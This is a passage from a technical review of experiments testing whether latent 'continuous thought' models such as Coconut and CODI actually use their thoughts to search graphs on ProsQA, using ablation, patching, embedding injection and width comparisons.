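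Aswal and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger pretrained model from Meta. Pause-as-thought again matched Coconut. Its correct share rose from 67.0% after one thought to 91.8% after four, while Coconut's rose from 66.8% to 90.7%. The inversion did not recur. Perturbed Coconut's correct share stayed between 85% and 91%, and its spread fell from 0.44 to 0.22. The finding about feedback holds in both models, but the effect of the changed curriculum depends on the model.

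Their test of the alternating pattern in CODI's arithmetic had a similar result. CODI's thoughts decoded to a correct intermediate value about 70% to 75% of the time at every other position, and almost never at the positions between. But a GPT-2 model trained only on written solutions also alternated when they forced thought positions on it, with rates of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions. Pause-as-thought did not alternate, but its overall rate was higher than CODI's (62.1% against 41.5%).

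Attention to the thoughts was not specific to the trained model either. Just before answering, untrained GPT-2 put a substantial share of its attention on forced thought positions, which it had never learned to use, while the trained Coconut model put little on its own.

### What the control test rules out

The test rules out the narrowing tree as evidence for feedback, but it does not show that the two models work the same way internally. Coconut might use its feedback to reach a result that pause-as-thought reaches within its layers. Testing this requires changing the thoughts rather than decoding them.

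Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut with 256 examples per update and pause-as-thought with 128, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. This mismatch is unlikely to explain why the two curves agree so closely, though it could account for small differences between them.

A larger concern is that Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model may not behave like the one behind the original tree. In Hao and colleagues' example, lempus alone had a value of 0.33 after one thought. In Aswal and colleagues' model, the combined value of all candidates after one thought averaged 0.00 to two decimal places, so the early rows of the table compare tiny probabilities. This is probably because the model spent its last 20 epochs on questions with six thoughts and no written steps, and lost the ability to continue after one. The model that Hao and colleagues probed could still write a solution after one thought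 or none.

Perturbed Coconut is closer to the original model in this respect. It kept training on the earlier stages, and its candidates had a combined value of 0.97 after one thought. Its spread also fell from 0.46 to 0.32 between the first and second thoughts, the only two for which Hao and colleagues reported narrowing, while the spread of ordinary Coconut stayed level. The perturbed model may therefore be the better stand-in for the original. Its matched control would be a pause-as-thought model trained with the same mixture of stages, but Aswal and colleagues did not include one. Their result is firm for the narrowing they measured over four thoughts, but it is less direct evidence about the original two-step tree.

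Another of their measurements helps to explain why the tree changes at all. In ordinary Coconut, copying the previous thought predicts the next one with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and for pause-as-thought the R² is 0.999. The thoughts hardly change, although the directions that most affect the loss vary more than the rest. Yet Coconut's share of correct choices rises by 30 percentage points between the second and fourth thoughts.

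Much of that rise may come from the changing set of candidates. ProsQA solutions take 3.8 steps on average, so the answer usually becomes a candidate at the third or fourth thought, when the share jumps. If the model has favoured the answer from the start, as the belief charts suggest, the tree will seem to converge on it as soon as it becomes a candidate. Plotting the answer's value at every step, including those before it becomes a candidate, would show whether the model reaches the answer by searching or favours it from the start.

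All the models in this test started from pretrained GPT-2 or Llama. The test did not include the two-layer model trained from scratch, so it does not refute the evidence from that model's attention, overlaps or step-by-step belief chart. There is also reason to expect a different result with two layers. A twelve-layer pause-as-thought model has twelve rounds of attention in which to follow edges, but a two-layer one would have only two, however many fixed tokens it received, which leaves little room for a path of three or four edges.

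The closest existing comparison is the two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained to answer immediately, which got about 75% of questions right. The missing control is a two-layer pause-as-thought model trained with the same curriculum. If it also stayed near 75% and its deeper nodes did not gain support at later steps, the progression in the real model would be much stronger evidence for feedback. If its nodes still gained support in order of depth, the correlation of 0.833 would reflect the training targets rather than a search.

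## Removing the thoughts to see whether the answer depends on them

Removing a thought can show whether the model needs it, which decoding the thought can't. The simplest ablation skips all the thoughts, so the model answers straight after reading the question. If accuracy stays the same, a display of the thoughts shows something the answer doesn't require. If accuracy falls, the thoughts contribute something, though they don't necessarily carry out a search.

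The hand-built search gives a more exact prediction, that accuracy should stay at chance until the number of thoughts equals the distance to the answer, then jump to 100%. For example, suppose the graph is r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c, b→d and m→n, with root r and candidates d and n. With no thoughts, the answer token can use only r, so r, d and n tie for the highest score. After one thought, r, a, b, d and n tie. After two, d alone scores highest. Chance is 50% if the test compares only the two candidates. If the model may name any node, chance in this example is a third with no thoughts and a fifth after one.

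### Fine-tuned models keep their accuracy

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They then removed all the thoughts and checked which of the two candidates each model gave the higher probability. Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts from their GPT-2 models, including the controls from their search-tree experiment.

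| Model | Study | ProsQA accuracy with thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, Coconut | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, Coconut | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, Coconut | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
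| GPT-2, pause-as-thought | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-2, perturbed Coconut | Aswal and colleagues | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, CODI | Aswal and colleagues | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Without their thoughts, the ordinary Coconut models lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, or three of the 300 validation questions. These are net changes, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. For example, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' GPT-2 got 17 test questions right only with its thoughts.

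Perturbed Coconut, probably the better stand-in for the model behind the original search tree, loses 4.2 points of accuracy without its thoughts. This loss is hard to interpret because the model continued to train on written solutions, so without thoughts it may write out its steps instead of answering immediately. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-1B, none of the four models, including the perturbed one, lost accuracy.

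Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the model after each number of thoughts from zero to five and compared its answer with the one it gave after all six. They recorded the percentage of thoughts completed when the answer first matched and when it stopped changing. For example, an answer that first matches after two of six thoughts and stays the same from the fourth onwards scores 33% and 67%. For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, both averages were 0.0%. A GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps needed 92.0% of them for a first match and 97.7% for a stable one.

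Removing thoughts could change the model's confidence without changing its answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. On average, it was close to 1 however many thoughts the model had.

In another test, they kept all six positions but replaced each thought with the average thought at that position over the validation set. This removes question-specific information but keeps the model's inputs fairly typical. Accuracy on ProsQA changed by at most 0.2 points, so the fine-tuned models need neither the extra positions nor the content of the thoughts.

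### The gain comes mostly from training

If the thoughts are unnecessary, something else must explain why Coconut beats a model trained to answer immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 models scored 98.0% with Coconut and 76.0% with immediate answers. But the Coconut model's training also included the written solutions and twice as many passes through the data.

To separate these advantages from the effect of the thoughts themselves, they trained each model to answer immediately, after written steps or after thoughts. A special token selects the mode.

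| Model and method | Immediate answer | Written steps | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 79.8% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |

GPT-2's accuracy when answering immediately rose from 76.0% to 94.2%, which accounts for most of the 22-point gap, and thoughts added nothing further. The three-mode models were trained directly to answer immediately, so their results show what GPT-2 can learn rather than what an ordinary Coconut model does. The early-stopping test used ordinary Coconut models, which had no such training and still answered correctly without thoughts.

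In an appendix, Dilgren and Wiegreffe compare their results with the case for breadth-first search. They expect that the model would have given the final answer without any thoughts if Hao and colleagues had asked for it, instead of making the model continue in words. Their own experiments support this.

They also reinterpret Hao and colleagues' finding that probability concentrates on one candidate by the second thought, saying that this candidate is the model's final answer. That doesn't seem to fit the tree, because its candidates at that point are at most two edges from the root, while ProsQA answers are at least three edges away.

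Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that a model might search while reading the prompt, or use its thoughts to search when they are not cut short. But they rule out the claim that a fine-tuned model needs its thoughts to do well on ProsQA.

### An unneeded thought can still influence the answer

A network may have several routes to the same answer. If one runs through the thoughts and another runs directly from the prompt, removing the thoughts leaves the second intact, even if both were active before. Aswal and colleagues made this argument against dividing thoughts into "used" and "bypassed", and tested it by changing the thoughts instead of removing them.

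Their first method was activation patching. They ran the model on one question and saved its hidden states, then ran it on a partner question with a different answer. During the second run, they replaced the hidden states at chosen positions with the saved ones and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the first output after patching) / (distance before patching).

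The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If patching reduces it from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75.

On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues restored much of the original output by patching the prompt positions, but patching the thoughts had almost no effect, even when they patched all of them together. On arithmetic problems, patching all the thoughts gave the best recovery for the GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI, so the method can detect influential thoughts.

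The ProsQA result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the partner question usually lists different candidates. If the patched thought holds the first graph's nodes but the prompt lists the second graph's candidates, the hand-built search gives the first answer no candidate bonus, so that answer can't score higher than all the others. Even a model that depended entirely on its thoughts could therefore show poor recovery. A stricter test would use two questions with the same candidates and almost the same edges, so that only the reachable candidate differed.

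For their second method, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which a small change to a thought would most affect the loss. They kept enough of these directions to account for 95% of the measured sensitivity and rescaled the thought along them:

new thought = old thought + (α − 1) × (part of the old thought along the sensitive directions).

Setting α = 0 removes the sensitive part, and α = 1 leaves it unchanged. Aswal and colleagues tried values up to 100. Removing the sensitive part did not reduce accuracy on ProsQA. At high values of α, however, the answers of both Coconut and pause-as-thought flipped much more often than they did when the same number of random directions was amplified.

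The flips show that thoughts can influence the answer, but only under an extreme change. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can push a model into states it would never normally reach. The random control uses the same number of directions but does not match the size of the change. Eight random directions in a space of 768 dimensions account for about 1% of a vector's squared length. If eight sensitive directions accounted for half of it, the same α would move the thought about seven times as far.

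Pause-as-thought's answers also flip when the thoughts are removed, although it feeds nothing back from one position to the next. These flips are therefore not evidence that the model passes a search frontier from thought to thought.

### Tasks on which fine-tuned models do use their thoughts

The results are different for arithmetic. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. Replacing thoughts with their averages lowered the accuracy of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's two GPT-2 models by 26.0 and 31.5 points. When Chen and colleagues stopped a GPT-2 Coconut model early on MultiArith, a set of simpler problems, its accuracy was 41.7% after four thoughts and 70.0% after five. Fine-tuning a pretrained model evidently doesn't prevent it from using thoughts, so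 the ProsQA result must depend partly on the task.

Removing the thoughts can even improve accuracy. Perturbed Coconut rose from 30.8% to 39.1% on GSM8K after its thoughts were removed, close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written steps. It probably went back to writing out its solutions. A test that removes thoughts without checking what the model writes instead may therefore compare two kinds of reasoning.

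Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero, let the model recompute all later thoughts and counted how often the answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. The effect varied between steps and in several cases was largest at the middle steps.

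The hand-built search would be much more fragile. A zeroed thought contains no nodes, so no edge is active and the search has nothing to expand. Removing any thought before the search reaches the answer should therefore make it fail. Li and colleagues did not test a graph task, but their method would suit the two-layer model well.

Li and colleagues also measured how zeroing one thought changed the probability the model assigned to the right answer at each later step. In written reasoning, the largest effect usually appeared at the next step. With continuous thoughts, it often appeared several steps later, which they interpret as influence that bypasses the thoughts in between. But the model recomputes those thoughts, so the effect could also pass through each of them and become visible only near the end. Arrows drawn from these measurements would show the total effect of one thought on another,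 which may be indirect.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With Llama 3 8B, swapping written reasoning reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping continuous thoughts left it at about 61%. Swapping continuous thoughts still changed 17.9% of the answers, but about as many became right as became wrong. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, so they may never have learned to put anything useful into them for exam questions.

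Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut training encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data.

In one experiment, each training question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, came with a passage related to the correct answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

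The model relied on the passages much more from the second epoch of training, when thoughts began to replace written steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts encourage shortcuts. But they did not train a comparison model on the same biased data with written steps throughout, so the increase could simply be due to longer training on that data.

ProsQA also has a possible shortcut. The descendants of its two starting nodes never mix, so a model could answer by checking which candidate is in the same cluster as the root, without following the direction of the arrows. GPT-2 has twelve layers to do this before its first thought.

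### The two-layer model does depend on its thoughts

All the ProsQA models that managed without thoughts were pretrained and then fine-tuned. The graph display was built for a two-layer model trained from scratch, and removing its thoughts has a very different effect. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' main run fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. They also trained three models at each depth from different random seeds:

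| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% ± 0.9 | 30.9% ± 8.4 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
| 4 | 96.9% ± 1.2 | 33.2% ± 25.0 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4% ± 2.5 | 67.9% ± 5.5 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 71.7% ± 8.8 | 54.4% ± 23.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

This resolves the apparent conflict between the studies. A fine-tuned GPT-2 can answer ProsQA questions without its thoughts, but the two-layer model can't. On this task, the answer therefore depends on the thoughts displayed for the two-layer model, but not on those displayed for GPT-2.

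The table also changes the likely explanation, since depth may matter as much as pretraining. From single runs, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues concluded that a from-scratch model still relies on its thoughts when it is as deep and wide as GPT-2. With three seeds, however, the average loss from removing the thoughts at twelve layers is smaller than its standard deviation, and one of the four-layer models scored 61.8% without thoughts. The twelve-layer models are poor evidence either way, because they had not learned the task well.

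The effect of removing the thoughts also depends on width, and the models that solve the task best lose the most accuracy. Two-layer models with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer scored at most 64.9% with thoughts and lost less than three points without them. At a width of 256, accuracy was 75.4% with thoughts and 27.2% without. At 768, the width used for the display, it was 96.7% with thoughts and 32.0% without.

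### Why the score falls below 50%

A model that lost only the result of its search should guess, and it would score about 50% if it had to choose between two candidates. A score of 13.8% would then mean that it chose the wrong candidate 86% of the time, which would require it to have some information about the answer.

More likely, the model outputs nodes that aren't candidates. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe a two-way comparison for their fine-tuned models, but not for the ones trained from scratch. Their narrowest two-layer model scored only 40.8% with its thoughts, which also suggests other answers were possible.

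The curriculum could lead the model to name other nodes. Most of its stages train the model to predict the next node on the solution path, and none trains it to give the final answer without any thoughts. When the thoughts are removed, the model may therefore name a node close to the root, which the test counts as wrong. Removing the thoughts would then have changed which question the model answers, as well as the information it has for answering.

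Other results also suggest that the 65-point loss exaggerates what the thoughts contribute. Thoughts add only about 20 points to the roughly 75% that Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model scored when trained to answer immediately. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model with a width of 64 scored 62.3% without thoughts, almost twice the score of the model with a width of 768. The wider model surely has at least as much capacity to answer immediately, but it was trained to answer from a state that the ablation removed.

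The result is therefore good evidence that the two-layer model depends on its thoughts, but it doesn't show what they contain. The model might need them to encode a single path, a frontier or the whole reachable set, or it might need only the extra positions, whatever vectors they hold. Replacing the thoughts with average ones, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe do, would test that last possibility, because the model would still have its usual number of thoughts.

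A more direct test of the search would be to stop the two-layer model after each thought and compare only the two candidates. On a four-step question, the hand-built search would have 50% accuracy after one, two or three thoughts and 100% after four. If the trained model scored well above 50% after two thoughts, it would have to be using something besides a forward search from the root, perhaps a search back from the candidates.

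### Keeping only one node

Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test. They replaced one thought with the embedding of its most probable token, which delayed the right answer. This disrupts the model less than removing every thought, because the number of steps stays the same and the model can already continue from a single node's embedding, as it does from the root at the start of the search.

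If the model is doing breadth-first search, the delay should occur only when the remaining node doesn't lead to the answer. In the small graph, thought 1 holds r, a and b. If only b remains, the next thought holds b, c and d, so the search reaches the answer, d, on time. If only a remains, the search reaches c and stops without finding d.

Chen and colleagues report the effect only for all cases combined, which makes it hard to compare with this prediction. The trained model tends to favour nodes on the solution path, so the remaining node should often lead to the answer and cause no delay. The large average delay may mean that the most probable token is often the wrong one. Alternatively, the thought may contain something else that later steps need, or the embedding may be too short or too long for the next step to work properly. The random control doesn't rule out a length problem, because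 it matches how far the vector moves, not the length of the resulting vector. One could distinguish these explanations by rescaling the embedding to the length of the original thought and reporting separately the cases where the remaining node leads to the answer.

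## Adding a node to a thought and following the effect

Adding a node to a thought, instead of removing the thought, gives a search a second place to start, and breadth-first search predicts where it should go from there. In *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, Bauer tried this on the two-layer model, using graphs in which the wrong candidate, n, sits at the end of a chain that the root can't reach. Bauer added the embedding of the chain's first node to the thought at step 0 and watched whether the search found n:

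new thought = old thought + α × (embedding of the chain's first node).

Bauer measured the strength α relative to the length of the current thought, so at α = 1 the added vector was about as long as the thought. In a second version, Bauer replaced the thought with the vector.

### What breadth-first search predicts

The eleven-node graph used earlier to draw a trace has two branches below the root, r→a→c→t and r→b→d→e. It also has the chain p3→p2→p1→n and the trap edge n→e. The correct candidate is t, and the injected node is p3 (Bauer's pppn).

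| Step | New nodes from r | New nodes from p3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | p3 |
| 1 | a, b | p2 |
| 2 | c, d | p1 |
| 3 | t, e | n |

The chain is as long as the path to t, so both candidates should arrive at step 3. Which one should be stronger depends on how the model treats unequal weights.

In the hand-built search of Zhu and colleagues, the strength α at which p3 is added hardly matters. The first layer's feed-forward network sets every weight above 1/(2√N) to 1 and all others to 0, where N is the largest number of nodes the model must handle. For eleven nodes the threshold is 0.15. The network drops p3 if its weight is below that, and otherwise gives it the same weight as r, whether α is 0.2 or 10. Both candidates then end up in the last thought with equal weight, so adding p3 can produce a tie but can never put n ahead.

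Zhu and colleagues show in *Emergence of Superposition* that each node in their simplified model passes on weight in proportion to the weight it has, so the model predicts a gradual effect. If r starts with weight 1 and p3 with weight α, then at step 3 t has weight μ³ and n has weight αμ³, where μ is the strength of one search step. The two candidates tie when α = 1, and n leads when α is higher.

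### What the display showed

After the injection, p3 turned orange and the edges near it brightened. The overlaps then moved along the chain towards n. At α = 1, the thought still overlapped more with t than with n. Bauer describes this strength as not enough to change the model's conclusion, but both versions of the algorithm predict only a tie here, which a slight preference for t would decide.

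The trained model's attention seemed to favour the right branch by about 60 to 40 at the first step, a factor of 1.5. If t's branch gained the same factor over the chain at each of three steps, α would have to exceed 1.5³, or about 3.4, before n took the lead.

When Bauer replaced the thought instead of adding to it, the leading candidate did change. This is expected from the search, since r is gone and only n can be reached. But we learn little about continuous thoughts from this result, because thought 0 is the root's embedding in the prompt. Replacing it with p3's embedding at its normal length produces exactly the input for an ordinary question whose root is p3, and the model answers that question correctly.

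The same point limits the addition experiment, because adding p3 at step 0 changes the prompt before the model has produced any thoughts. The experiment does show that the model can start from a mixture of two roots, which never occurred in training, and search outwards from both. This is good evidence that its search step works on sums of nodes.

This result isn't evidence that adding a node to a later thought would have the same effect. Ștefănescu's branch edits mattered only at the final readout, which suggests that it might not. The two results would be compatible if the model read its starting nodes from the prompt but relied less on individual nodes in later thoughts.

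### Stronger injections

Bauer repeated the injection at many strengths on many randomly generated graphs with a branching factor of 3, which the post calls typical of the training set. The plots show the average overlap of the thought with t, n and p3 at each step. (The text once gives the injected node as ppn, the next node in the chain, but the captions say pppn. A search from ppn would reach n at step 2, before it reached t.)

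At step 0, the overlap with p3 necessarily rises in a straight line as α increases, because Bauer added p3's embedding and then measured the overlap with it. The overlaps with t and n also change at step 0, before the model has computed anything, because p3's embedding is not at right angles to theirs. The slopes of these two lines are the inner products of p3's embedding with those of t and n.

By step 3 the effect is no longer linear. With a strong enough injection, n overtakes t on average. The simplified model can produce this reversal, but the hand-built search can't. Part of the rise in n could still come from similar embeddings. If the last thought still holds some p3, and p3's embedding resembles n's, the thought's overlap with n rises without any search along the chain. Reversing the edge p2→p1 would separate this similarity from search, because the prompt's tokens and the injected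 vector would stay the same but p3 would no longer lead to n.

At still higher strengths, the gap between the candidates collapses. Bauer reports that an injection ten times the length of the thought breaks the reasoning, and compares this to what usually happens when researchers add large vectors to a model's hidden states. The simplified model doesn't predict this collapse, because as α grows, t's share of the thought approaches zero and n's share levels off, so n should stay ahead.

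One possible cause is that the search runs one step late. Each layer in a GPT-2-style model rescales its input before computing an output, so the output doesn't grow with α, and then adds that output to the vector it received. In normal use, the trained model nearly drops the root after one step. With a vector ten times too long, it may fail to remove p3, so thought 1 would again consist mostly of p3 and the search would reach only p1 at step 3. If this is right, n should take the lead after a fourth thought. Shrinking the sum to the length of the original thought should also reduce the problem, although at α = 10 the root would make up only about a tenth of that length.

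### Averages and single graphs

The error bars show standard deviations and are large. Bauer concludes that injection steers the model on average but not reliably on a single graph. That may be true, but the plots can't establish it, because they show the spread of each overlap separately. Suppose the overlaps with t and n each have a standard deviation of 2 across graphs, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so a reversal could happen on nearly every graph even if the error bars overlap heavily.

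They could also hide one that often fails. If n's lead is normally distributed across graphs, with a mean of half its standard deviation, n is ahead on 69% of graphs. One could answer the question directly by plotting the share of graphs on which n leads at each strength.

### Smaller and larger graphs

Bauer also varied the branching factor. With a factor of 2, a strong injection still reversed the candidates at step 3. With a factor of 5, the thought overlapped more with n than with t even at α = 0, so the model had failed without any injection. The post is less clear about small graphs, since according to its summary reasoning breaks there too. If it does, lack of room in the vector can't be the whole explanation, because small graphs need less room.

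A short calculation suggests that Bauer's suspicion that larger graphs exhaust the space available for embeddings is unlikely to be correct. The overlap between a fixed unit vector and a random one has a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.036 for the model's 768 dimensions. Adding nodes doesn't change this figure as long as the thought has length one, but it weakens the signal, because each of k equally weighted nodes has an overlap of about 1/√k with the thought.

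Bauer does not give the number of nodes, so it helps to consider two layouts. If five paths of three edges leave the root and no other node branches, the search has reached 16 nodes by step 3. Each node then has an overlap of 0.25, seven times the chance level. If every node has five children, the search has reached 156 nodes and the overlap is 0.080, a little over twice the chance level. Even in this second layout, chance would put n ahead of t on only about 6% of graphs. The layout is also improbable, because even a branching factor of 3 would give 40 reachable nodes, about as many as there are tokens in the model's whole vocabulary.

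Assuming that the directions are random is also pessimistic. In 768 dimensions, forty vectors can all be at right angles to each other, so training could have removed all chance overlap.

The hand-built weights would tolerate less. Their second-layer filter gives full weight to any node above 1/(4N), which is 0.011 for 23 nodes. With random embeddings, many unreached nodes would pass that threshold by chance and join the search. The trained model has no such abrupt filter, so it probably doesn't have this weakness.

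Attention is a more likely cause of the failure. Bauer suggests that the model may not have learned attention matrices that extend to larger graphs. The hand-built search shows how that could happen. An edge's attention score is proportional to the weight of its source node in the thought. With 9 equally weighted frontier nodes, each has weight 1/3, and with 25 each has 1/5, so the scores fall by 40%. If active edges had led the others by 5 before the softmax, they would now lead by 3, and the preference for each active edge would drop from about 150 to 1 to about 20 to 1, in a graph with more competing edges. The hand-built model avoids this because its scores are set to be sharp enough for its largest graph, but training doesn't optimize a model's scores for graphs outside its training data.

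### Nodes with similar embeddings

Random embeddings would overlap only slightly, but the trained embeddings are not random. Bauer's plot of the inner products between all pairs of token embeddings shows strong overlap among the special tokens, such as the edge token and the question marker. Node tokens 28 to 30 also overlap with these special tokens, and tokens from about 23 to 27 overlap strongly too. Because the plot shows inner products instead of cosines, some of this overlap may be due to long embedding vectors.

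Overlaps of this kind can distort a display far more than crowding can. Suppose a thought holds three nodes whose embeddings are at right angles to each other, so each has an overlap of 0.58. An unreached node whose embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with one of them and 0 with the others has an overlap of 0.29, so the display would show it half as brightly as a stored node. If its cosine is 0.5 with two of the three, its overlap is 0.58 and it looks the same as a stored node. If its cosine is 0.5 with all three, its overlap is 0.87 and it would be the brightest node.

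The similarity could also mislead the model into adding p2 to the search without any injection. If p3's embedding resembles b's, a thought that holds b partly matches the edge p3→p2. The graph would then show a search spreading along the chain because of the similar embeddings rather than the path from the root. Bauer did see some overlap with p3 in the original trace.

Bauer's explanation for the overlapping node tokens is that they tend to lie on the path to the target in the training data, which would let the model favour them. The generated graphs may have removed that correlation. *Emergence of Superposition* offers some support for this idea, because Zhu and colleagues shuffled the node labels there "to avoid prediction bias", which they had not done for the model Bauer used.

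Frequency is another possible cause. Training graphs have 22.8 nodes on average, so if the labels run in order, the highest labels appear only in unusually large graphs. A token that is rarely the correct output mostly receives updates that push its score down. If the model uses the same vectors for input and output, as GPT-2 does, these updates push the embeddings of all such tokens in similar directions. The edge token and the question marker are never correct outputs, so this would explain why the last few node tokens resemble them.

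A model trained with shuffled labels should avoid both problems, because every node token would be equally common and equally likely to lie on the solution path. That would make it a better model for injection experiments.

### Keeping only the strongest node

If larger graphs did overload the thought, discarding most of its nodes might help. Bauer tested this by projecting the thought at each step onto the embedding of the node with the largest overlap, which makes the search closer to depth-first. For graphs with more nodes than the model has tokens for, Bauer used random vectors of the usual length as the extra embeddings. Bauer measured success by how much the projection increased t's lead over n.

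There may have been small gains at the step where the search should reach t, but the results were too noisy to tell. Bauer points out that the branches were deliberately symmetric, so the strongest node was on the right branch only by luck.

There was little to gain from the projection in the eleven-node graph. The full search reaches seven nodes by step 3, and t has an overlap of 0.38. With the projection, the model follows only one of two branches. If it picks the right one, the last thought before projection holds only c and t, and t has an overlap of 0.71. If it picks the wrong one, t has an overlap of 0. The average is 0.35, slightly below the full search's 0.38. With five branches of the same length, the projection lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.14. Accuracy would also fall. A model that guesses whenever t is missing from its last thought would be right 75% of the time with two branches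 and 60% with five.

The projection can help only if the model already ranks the right branch first. On ProsQA it often does, so ordinary test questions would be a fairer trial. The model also never learned to copy, match or expand the tokens that the extra embeddings represent, so a failure on the largest graphs might come from unfamiliar tokens rather than from too many nodes in one thought.

### How wide the vectors need to be

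Training models of different widths tests more directly whether they run out of room. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this in two experiments and concluded that width limits models trained from scratch much more than depth does.

In one experiment they kept the total size at about 15 million parameters by making the model narrower as they added layers. These results can be compared with their runs at a constant width of 768. All figures are accuracies with thoughts, averaged over three seeds.

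| Layers | Width at fixed size | Accuracy at fixed size | Accuracy at width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% ± 0.9 | 96.0% ± 0.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% ± 4.9 | 96.9% ± 1.2 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% ± 4.3 | 83.4% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% ± 7.1 | 71.7% ± 8.8 |

Extra depth accounts for most of the fall in accuracy at fixed size. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read that fall as a sign that shallow, wide models do better, but accuracy falls almost as much when layers are added and the width stays at 768. With eight or twelve layers, the narrow and wide models are practically equal. Depth may be harmful only under this training recipe, since Zhu and colleagues' twelve-layer model succeeded once it was trained for longer at a lower learning rate.

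Their other experiment is better evidence for a limit on width, because it compares models with the same number of layers. The middle column shows the width divided by eight, the number of attention heads.

| Width | Numbers per head | Accuracy, 2 layers | Accuracy, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| 128 | 16 | 67.1% | 61.3% |
| 256 | 32 | 75.4% | 66.6% |
| 384 | 48 | 91.6% | 90.5% |
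| 768 | 96 | 96.7% | 96.2% |

Extra layers did not make up for narrow vectors. At widths of 64 and below, the best result at any depth was 68.3%, from a model with twelve layers and a width of 64. Removing its thoughts lowered that result by less than three points, so the model had hardly learned to use them.

The trained models did poorly at a width of 128 and did not pass 90% until 384, which is wider than the theory seems to require. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a lower bound of about 28 dimensions, one for each node in a large graph. The hand-built search needs about 120, plus a few for position, so 128 should be enough. Zhu and colleagues add that the blocks could share space if their directions were nearly at right angles, which would reduce the required width further.

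The size of the attention heads may explain the gap. In the hand-built search, a single head compares the thought with the source of every edge, using query and key vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. A standard transformer divides its width among its heads. With eight heads, each would need about 40 dimensions, for a total width of 320. Accuracy rises most sharply between widths of 256 and 384, a range that includes this estimate.

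This could be a coincidence, since several heads might each handle some of the nodes. Changing the number of heads would test this. A model with a width of 256 and four heads has 64 dimensions per head and should do well, while one with a width of 384 and sixteen heads has 24 dimensions per head and should do poorly. Head size can't be the only factor, because Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model with a width of 384 reached 62.0%, against 91.6% here. The two studies also differed in node labels and training schedule.

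The width results suggest that limited capacity did not cause Bauer's failures. The model had a width of 768, more than twice what this estimate requires, and its vocabulary was the same size on every graph that used only its own tokens.

### A more decisive injection

Bauer's experiment is evidence that when an extra node is added to the model's input, activity spreads along that node's outgoing edges. Averages of attention can't support this claim. The effect is more specific than a general disturbance, and it occurs where it should according to the hand-built search. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's own thoughts work the same way, or whether the effect occurs on ordinary questions.

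Ordinary ProsQA questions already suit the test, because the wrong candidate's separate family supplies the chain. Injecting into thought 1 instead of thought 0 would leave the prompt untouched. In the eleven-node graph, the search then makes a different prediction for each vector:

| Vector added to thought 1 | Step at which n should appear |
|---|---|
| embedding of p1 | 2 |
| embedding of p2 | 3 |
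| embedding of p3 | 4 |
| embedding of p2, with the edge p1→n reversed | never |
| embedding of a node that is not in the graph | never |
| random vector of the same length | never |

The timing is hard to explain by similarity between the embeddings of p2 and n, which would raise the overlap with n at once, not two steps later. The random vector shows how much damage comes from the size of the change alone. The absent node is a stricter control because it has a typical node embedding, but the prompt contains no edge for it to activate.

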